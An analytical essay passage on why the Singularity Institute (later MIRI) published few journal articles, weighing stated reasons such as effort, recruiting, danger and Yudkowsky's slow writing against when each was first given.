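The best example on the other side is a dissertation that drew on Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the institute put on its website in 2001. The report described how to design the goals of a benevolent AI and how its psychology would probably differ from a human's. Some years later, Evan Williams, a philosophy student at Rutgers, wrote his dissertation on what to do when you aren't sure what is right. He examined strategies that would help people achieve many different goals, including those they might adopt on reflection. His introduction discussed Yudkowsky's report at greater length than his other two inspirations, works by Mill and Rawls.

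Students in one of the world's highest-ranked philosophy departments, at Rutgers, could evidently find the institute's work and take it seriously without a journal's approval. The reader who reported the dissertation in a comment on *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* still favoured journals. One dissertation in ten years is also little attention for a book-length report.

Wei Dai's cryptographic design did better, with about eighty citations by December 2009. He didn't name the design, but it was probably PipeNet, a system for communicating anonymously. Dai (1998), in *Wei Dai's original b-money announcement alongside PipeNet 1.1*, told the Cypherpunks mailing list that he had found attacks on the original version and fixed them. The new version prevented the recipient of a call from tracing the caller with the help of some of the network's switches.

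In the same message, Dai announced b-money, a proposal for electronic cash. By his account, it received a single academic citation over the next ten years. He believes that Bitcoin's anonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, reinvented the idea without having read about it, although Nakamoto's paper does cite b-money. PipeNet got about eighty times as many citations as b-money, even though both proposals appeared in the same message and b-money turned out to be more important. Posting online can therefore work very well or hardly at all, and a success like PipeNet isn't enough to estimate how often it works well.

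Dai also had advantages that the institute lacked. He was a skilled cryptographer who, according to the Bitcoin Wiki's page *Wei Dai*, wrote a cryptographic library widely used in academia and business. Specialists in his field read the mailing list and could test a protocol by trying to break it. Few academic philosophers read LessWrong, and they couldn't test an unfinished decision theory that way.

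Nakamoto's Bitcoin paper is an even more famous example of self-publishing. *The Satoshi effect* (Financial Cryptography, 2015) compared the Bitcoin paper's citations with those of papers from three refereed conferences in 2009, and treated its success as a challenge to academic review. But this compares the most successful self-published paper in the field with ordinary conference papers, and leaves out the other proposals for electronic money that people posted online and nobody read. Bitcoin also came with working software, so people could try it without waiting for peer review.

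### What citations can show

Citations of the institute's own work allow only a rough comparison between venues. In April 2011 a LessWrong reader checked Google Scholar and found that each of Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* had more citations than his online introduction to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The chapters, published in 2008, were much newer, and the reader expected the gap to grow. The reader gave no citation counts.

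This slightly favours academic books over websites, but the works differ in more than where they appeared. People who learn a standard theorem from a tutorial have little reason to cite the tutorial, while people who write about AI risk have a reason to cite an early survey of the subject. The chapters were also free on the institute's website, so publication in the book can't account for all their citations. *Creating Friendly AI* or *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* would be a closer comparison, because both were about the same subject as one of the chapters.

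Journal articles are even harder to compare with the reports. *Creating Friendly AI* had eleven years to collect citations before the first articles came out. Even a comparison many years later would be hard to interpret, because Yudkowsky wrote most of the best-known reports and other people wrote the early articles.

Some of the citations also came from the institute. The two sentences that Hibbard quoted contain four references, three to Yudkowsky, including one to *Creating Friendly AI*, and one to a chapter by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm. It was reasonable to cite them, since they were the people who had written on the subject. But a useful count would exclude the institute's citations of its own work, because a rise in those could simply mean that it was writing more papers.

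Citations are also a poor measure of how many people outside academia read a paper. Vance's example was John Ioannidis, whose paper "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False" is famous. She said an earlier paper of his on genetics had even more citations, over 1,300, but that no one outside the field had heard of it. The institute wanted donors and programmers as well as professors, so it could reasonably have preferred a widely read essay to a widely cited article.

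### The people who never came

A bigger problem is that all these cases involve people who did find the work. Muehlhauser surveyed people who already worked on existential risk, so his survey can show that some of them arrived through papers, but not how many others would have come if there had been more papers. It leaves out, for example, a decision theorist who never heard of the institute in 2005 but might have become interested through an article.

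Counting recruits by how they found the institute makes the blog posts look more effective than they were. By 2009 the institute's supporters had written hundreds of posts and hardly any papers, so most recruits would have come through the posts even if each paper was far more effective. The institute needed to compare what the next paper would bring with what the same hours of blogging would bring. The posts had already reached many of the people who like that kind of writing, while a first journal article would have reached new readers, though perhaps not many.

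The lack of evidence doesn't support the case for papers either. Most academic articles get little attention, and the institute could have published five that nobody read. It would then have learned that journals didn't bring readers, recruits or criticism, whereas in 2011 nobody knew whether they would.

In a later EA Forum discussion of papers and books, one commenter said they had dismissed Yudkowsky's ideas for years as "glib and crankish" because of his writing style. They took AI risk seriously only when Bostrom wrote about it. More essays wouldn't have helped with this reader, who had already found Yudkowsky's and rejected them for their style. Others in the community loved that style, and we can't tell from one person's memory how common this reaction was.

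The writer whose post they were answering thought that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had done more for AI safety than dozens of papers could have. The book was only moderately cited then, but it had provoked discussion among scientists and technologists. This counts against journals as a way to reach the public, but it is weaker evidence for skipping them, because Bostrom had built an academic reputation with his papers before he wrote the book.

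### Later arguments among AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers were still having the same argument in 2023. David Krueger, a machine learning academic, urged them to write up more of their work for machine learning conferences. One researcher replied that this would at least halve real progress on some projects, especially if people chose their topics to suit reviewers. He had worked on AI safety full time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it. Instead, he wrote blog posts for neuroscientists and emailed them questions about their papers. Sometimes an author told him that he might be the first person to have read a paper closely, apart from its referees and the author's collaborators.

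His critics said he was unusually energetic and had a PhD, which many newcomers lack. One of them argued that researchers weigh the effort of writing a paper against only their own benefit, when most of the benefit goes to other people. This applies even more strongly to a charity like the Singularity Institute, whose purpose was to benefit other people. The same critic thought much unreviewed work would quickly fail review because it unknowingly repeated earlier work. He suggested starting with preprints, which give other researchers something to cite without the effort of a full review.

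Dai's own theory of 2009, now known as updateless decision theory, shows both sides of this. An agent that follows it chooses the policy that would have looked best before it saw any evidence. Dai later wondered on LessWrong why academics had neither adopted nor reinvented the theory. Commenters replied that it wasn't rigorous enough, that he had never published a paper on it, and that philosophers had been discussing a similar idea, called resolute choice, since about 1990. One quoted the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, who had said it was unclear whether the online community's decision theories were real rivals to the standard ones or just intriguing ideas.

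Dai answered that academics had the pieces but hadn't put them together. He admitted that nobody had found a rigorous version without serious problems, and that he disliked writing academic papers. Writing a paper would have led him to the related work sooner, but he or a reviewer would still have had to solve those problems to produce a rigorous version.

Reading papers can save a researcher from repeating old work, but it had also led Dai to accept an assumption he later rejected. Before he read Yudkowsky's posts, he had assumed that philosophers must be right to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and had built a much more complicated theory to get that answer.

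More recently, Dai has said that he would like philosophers to start by making the hard philosophical problems in AI safety "more legible" to AI researchers, important decision makers and the public, not necessarily by trying to solve them. Muehlhauser wanted papers for much the same purpose in 2012, though Dai doesn't say that philosophers should use journals for this.

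## Whether the reasons came before or after the fact

An after-the-fact excuse is a reason someone gives later to defend a choice it didn't guide. It may still be a good reason. A group could stay out of journals for years because nobody got round to submitting anything, and only afterwards notice that journals are slow. So we can't tell whether the danger, effort and recruiting reasons influenced anyone at the time by judging how good they are.

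Three questions help to tell whether a reason guided the staff's choice or was found afterward to justify it. Did the staff give the reason before they made the choice? Could someone who knew the reason have predicted other things the staff did that nobody was using it to defend? Did the staff behave differently once the reason stopped applying? The answers aren't conclusive, because people often act on reasons they haven't put into words, especially if nobody has asked, and they can also think of an excuse early and repeat it for years.

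### Openness in the early years

Yudkowsky originally wanted almost everything to be public. In *The Plan to Singularity* he proposed to develop the core of an AI as open-source software, because he thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. He expected each brilliant idea to use up more of a closed project's resources but to attract more programmers to an open one. He wanted to run the institute just as openly and publish its accounts, including everyone's salary. He wrote that secrecy "usually serves nobody but the people holding the secret".

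He was already worried about human extinction, but he expected nanotechnology to cause it. He wanted an AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. On that view, spreading ideas about AI made people safer.

The institute gave up the open-source plan soon after it opened. In a note he added to the document, Yudkowsky explained that he now understood better how to build a "seed AI", his term for a simple AI that redesigns itself, and thought a small private team might need fewer resources than he had expected. If the problem turned out to be harder, the old strategies would still be "a valid fallback plan". He is unlikely to have kept open-source AGI as a fallback if he had dropped it for being too dangerous, so the danger reason probably did not start here.

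In July 2001 someone asked Yudkowsky whether open-sourcing the early work would be a bad thing, and whether part-time volunteers could damage the mission. In *question for the singularity institute people*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave three practical objections and did not mention danger, though the question practically invited him to. Open source works best when programmers already understand what they are building. An open-source project is hard to start without a program that does something interesting. Open source also suits loosely coordinated volunteers, whereas an AI would need a tightly knit team, at least at first.

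He also made his theory of how general intelligence works public. In November 2002 a sceptic on a mailing list asked how to catch up with the subject, and Yudkowsky referred him to the online preprint of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". He later wanted to keep this kind of knowledge within a small group.

### What Yudkowsky said about papers before 2009

In April 2001, eight years before he complained about "dimwit status games", Yudkowsky still saw a use for peer review. Members of a mailing list were discussing physicists who relied on preprints and hardly used journals. In *Something Rotten at the Core of Science?*, Yudkowsky (2001) agreed that peer review had serious problems, but he was uneasy about replacing it. He thought preprints worked only while nearly all the contributors were already competent. Before giving up peer review, he wanted a thoroughly tested way to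 keep track of people's reputations. That is a reasonable account of what reviewers are for.

The subject came up again in November 2002, when Brian and Sabine Atkins could no longer afford to pay for Yudkowsky's research fellowship. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that it had been worth $24,000 a year plus free accommodation, and that another donor had covered only the next four months. He asked for suggestions, and Hal Finney, a member of the list, advised him to get a degree because credentials would make it easier to raise money.

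In *The nature of academia*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that a doctorate would be convenient but wasn't worth four or eight years. He thought he had almost no chance of selling his theory to academic AI researchers until he had built a working AI. Even if he got the doctorate, he argued, sceptics would just ask for experimental proof or call him another guy with a PhD, and he used Eric Drexler as his example. He made nearly the same argument six years later in "Is That Your True Rejection?", so he didn't invent it to answer the critics of 2009.

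Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher on the list, warned Yudkowsky that he might end up like the physicist Stephen Wolfram, working alone for decades on papers that other scientists ignored. Yudkowsky answered the next day that he had been thinking of submitting a paper, "Toward an Evolutionary Psychology of General Intelligence," to *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He expected it to take a couple of months away from building up the institute and writing about Friendly AI. In return, he expected to interest a few people, gain a little prestige and give something back to science. He would write the paper if that seemed worth more than anything else he could do with the time. But he wasn't going to spend his life writing papers, because "Academia is not the center of the world."

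Yudkowsky gave the effort reason here more than eight years before Muehlhauser's list. It is convincing because he was considering a specific paper for a specific journal, and he admitted that the paper would do some good. His message also makes it very unlikely that he held back because he thought publishing was dangerous. He said he was concerned about someone else building an unfriendly AI first, yet he was willing to send a theory of general intelligence to a journal if he could spare two months.

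His view of recruiting also changed. In 2002 he said his theory didn't need to convince the field, only to reach enough people who could help him build the AI. A paper was therefore one way to find recruits. By 2009 he wanted to find recruits before he wrote papers.

Sandberg (2002) thought Yudkowsky was underrating what academics could do for him. If Yudkowsky interested even a small part of the scientific community, he would get a lot of other people's brainpower and possibly real funding. Sandberg liked "Levels of Organization" because, unlike most of Yudkowsky's earlier essays, it showed how his ideas fitted in with other people's. He also pointed out that nobody had to work at a university to join the debate. This was good advice for Yudkowsky, who was about to run out of money. At the fellowship's old rate, two months of his time cost $4,000.

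In September 2007 Yudkowsky gave a less flattering explanation in *Why I'm Blooking*, which answered a blog reader who had asked why he was posting. He said he had "writer's molasses", which was like writer's block except that he did write, very slowly. He had plenty of ideas for papers, but each paper took him four months of full-time work, though he could write emails about as fast as he could type. He suspected that he kept rereading and adjusting formal documents as he wrote them, and he hoped that writing a post a day, to be edited into a book later, would cure him. He sometimes wondered whether he could become a respectable academic if he wrote at a respectable pace.

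He probably meant it when he said he wrote slowly, because nobody had accused him of anything and the explanation didn't make him look good. Slow writing is enough to explain why he had few papers, but not why he had no journal articles at all. Spending four months on one paper would have taken about 3% of his working time over ten years.

### The dates side by side

The table adds the later statements, which earlier sections discuss.

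| Date | Who | Reason given | What it was meant to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2001 | Yudkowsky | Open source suits other kinds of software | Keeping the AI's code private |
| November 2002 | Yudkowsky | Effort; no need for academic approval | Not writing more papers |
| September 2007 | Yudkowsky | Slow writing | Having few papers |
| December 2008 | Yudkowsky | Hard to write up | Not publishing his decision theory |
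| 2009 | Yudkowsky | Recruiting | Writing about rationality before doing the research |
| December 2009 | Yudkowsky | Approval is the wrong goal; the book comes first | Not publishing his decision theory |
| January 2010 | Yudkowsky | Danger | Keeping a theory of general intelligence private |
| February 2011 | Staff, to Karnofsky | Changes of direction | Having few achievements |
| February 2011 | Staff, to Karnofsky | Danger | Having no patents or products |
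| March 2011 | Yudkowsky | Wrong readers; too few writers | Not writing for philosophy journals |
| April 2011 | Muehlhauser | Effort; more readers online | Not publishing in journals |
| November 2011 | Shulman | Recruiting; danger | Having little AGI research to show |
| December 2011 | Muehlhauser | Effort; delay | Not trying harder to publish in journals |
| July 2012 | Muehlhauser | Too little money and support; building a movement first | Low output |

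Of the stated reasons, effort has the strongest claim to have come before the fact. Yudkowsky gave it two years after the institute opened, before he had made most of the choices it explains. His low opinion of academic approval is just as old, although he expressed it more politely in 2002 than he did later.

In 2009, after he had written most of his essays, Yudkowsky first described them as a way to find researchers. He had begun them in 2006, and when someone asked him in 2007 why he was writing them, he talked about his slow writing and a future book. Recruiting may still have been one of his reasons, since he could have chosen daily posts to write faster and rationality as their subject to attract the right people. But if recruiting had been his main reason, he would probably have mentioned it in 2007.

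He did not mention danger in any of his early statements about papers or open source. He wrote constantly on mailing lists, including SL4, where the institute's early supporters gathered, so he may have given this reason somewhere before 2010. Finding an earlier remark would change the date of the reason, but he would still have put his theory online in 2002.

Yudkowsky originally expected AI to be safe, so he had no reason then to hide ideas about it. He could change his mind honestly, and it was sensible to worry about danger once he understood the problem better. But that worry can't explain why the institute had no journal articles in its first years.

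### Muehlhauser's change of mind

Muehlhauser argued both sides of the question in public within a few weeks. By the time he wrote *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* in March 2011, the visiting fellows programme had accepted him and he had quit his job as a result. Some readers took the post as an ultimatum, so he added a note saying it was only advice. He suspected that many people at the institute already wanted to publish in journals but lacked the time and know-how.

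Muehlhauser moved to the Bay Area in April. On April 10 he posted his four reasons against journals in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* and said he had "recently been made aware" of them. A commenter asked whether he had only just heard these points or now found them more persuasive than before, and he said both. Another reader complained that four short points gave other people no means to change their minds, but Muehlhauser declined to elaborate.

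By December he was executive director, and he said in his video answers that the lack of journal articles had been his largest concern about the institute until he learned why it didn't push harder to publish them. He thought this made him "probably the perfect person" to answer the question.

The trouble with this account is that he had known most of the reasons in March.

| Reason in April | What he had written in March |
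|---|---|
| Free online papers have more readers and influence | The institute could put copies of its journal articles on its website |
| Articles take time, money and expertise | Writing for journals is "a lot of work" |
| Authors have to satisfy reviewers | Authors can learn the style and start with less prestigious journals |
| Collaborating with established academics is easier | Find a co-author who is an established academic |

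The oddest change, in the last row, is that Muehlhauser treated working with academics as the easiest way into a journal in March and as a reason to stay out of journals in April, because Shulman could influence what academics wrote without writing the papers himself. So Muehlhauser had learned few new facts and mainly weighed the old ones differently.

Muehlhauser also simplified his earlier position. In December he said that his March post had four reasons for publishing, but it had five. He had added the fifth, outside criticism, at a reader's suggestion. He may just have remembered the original version, but he left out the benefit that the institute could least easily get from its own supporters.

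One reading is that he found good reasons, because he could now see how few people were able to write papers and how much else they had to do. As an intern, he spent more than a hundred hours working with everyone in the organisation on its first strategic plan, and by December he was responsible for how they used their time. He also remained willing to disagree with his colleagues. In June 2012 he argued for papers again and told LessWrong readers that Yudkowsky found scholarly writing very difficult. He would not have done this if he only wanted to defend his colleagues.

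The other reading is that he adopted his new colleagues' defence. He changed his mind within weeks of joining them, before most of the work on the strategic plan and on little new evidence. He then presented their view as his own discovery, and his earlier criticism made him more persuasive in defending it.

Both are probably partly true, but his new colleagues had not agreed on a defence for him to take over.

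Two months before Muehlhauser's April list, the staff had told Karnofsky about their "push to get published in traditional academic journals". They named getting published as one of the main categories of the institute's work, and said it would improve their prestige and bring them into contact with other thinkers. Muehlhauser was therefore explaining why the institute didn't try harder to publish, when it had recently said it was trying to.

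Shulman, one of the two people responsible for academic papers, didn't share the new view either. In a comment under the April list, he wrote about Evan Williams, the Rutgers student whose dissertation drew on *Creating Friendly AI*. Readers could have taken the story as proof that the institute didn't need journals, so he added, "I do favor SIAI publishing in mainstream venues."

Muehlhauser's position in December was milder than his video suggested. When a commenter summed it up as "Publishing research would help, and we're working on it", he replied, "Correct!"

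For Muehlhauser himself, the first reading seems somewhat more likely to me than the second, because he later criticised the institute freely.

But his sincerity in 2011 is weak evidence of why the institute published little in the ten years before he arrived. He could have been right that publishing in journals was a poor use of time, even if nobody had avoided it for that reason.

### What else the staff did

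In 2008 the institute and Novamente, a company run by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, provided the first money for OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI. Goertzel also took the title of director of research at the institute. If fear of spreading dangerous knowledge had guided the whole institute, it would have avoided helping other people build AGI in public.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel didn't work closely, and Tyler Emerson, who ran the institute before Vassar, had the idea for the funding. So Yudkowsky may already have been worried while the institute was paying for open AGI code. The connection with OpenCog faded after Vassar took over in 2009. That fits a growing concern about danger, but the new leader may just have had other priorities.

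Better signs of the concern come from the end of that year. Salamon described the research on offer as "non-dangerous" in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, which was written to advertise a programme, not to defend a publication record. Yudkowsky's silence about his sessions with Herreshoff dates from the same period.

Yudkowsky's colleagues pursued academic publication despite his contempt for academic approval. In spring 2009 the institute advertised for people who had experience in academic writing and understood how journals handle submissions. According to *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, recruits might write conference and journal papers on how quickly an AI could improve itself, or on how many of its possible goals would be foreign to human values. Applicants wrote to Salamon, and conference papers by Yudkowsky's colleagues soon followed.

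His slow writing would explain more than the lack of papers, since he had the same trouble with book chapters, website material and talks. In 2007 he lost sleep and skipped exercise to prepare two talks while keeping up his daily posts, and he never finished the rationality book in the form he had planned. If he had avoided journals only because he despised them, he would have found the other documents easier.

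### After the shortages eased

After the institute hired Muehlhauser and Shulman as researchers in 2011, it issued many more reports and published its first journal articles. This is roughly what one would expect if a lack of writers had limited its output. But it still published most of the new work on its own website, as Muehlhauser had said it should.

Some core research was also being prepared for a journal. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser reported that a researcher was writing an article on a result from the November 2012 workshop and had just given a talk about it at Harvard. The result was about how a mathematical system could assign probabilities to statements about its own truth. Four years earlier, Yudkowsky had wanted people who worked directly on Friendly AI to keep away from papers.

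In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results inside the institute unless someone specifically decided to release them. It worried that the results might help people build more capable AI, and it thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each idea was safe to share.

By then the institute no longer lacked money or people who could write. In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted it about $2.1 million over two years, or roughly $1 million a year, about twice its entire yearly spending in early 2011. If effort and recruiting had been the only obstacles, it should have published more as they eased. Instead, it chose to publish less of its new work and accepted that donors would have less to judge it by.

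The policy is good evidence that the leaders took danger seriously in 2018. Researchers could still publish work the leaders considered harmless, and Soares's article on decision theory appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, although he and Levinstein had drafted it before the policy. But an institute with disappointing results would also find secrecy convenient. The policy also provides little evidence about the years before 2009, when AI was far less capable and Yudkowsky was posting his theory online.

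In December 2020 MIRI said that the research it had been keeping private had largely failed. Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in it to make it the institute's main effort. This was candid, since outsiders couldn't have found out for themselves, but readers still had no way to check whether the work had ever been dangerous.

Yudkowsky gives an older, undated account of his blogging years in *Overcoming Bias*, a page on his website. He recalls that he suspected he could write faster if he made himself publish every day, and calls the experiment "a smashing success". He doesn't mention recruiting there, and he hadn't in 2007 either. Posting daily did cure his slowness while he kept it up, but he used the extra speed to write more posts, and he was slow again when he returned to formal documents.
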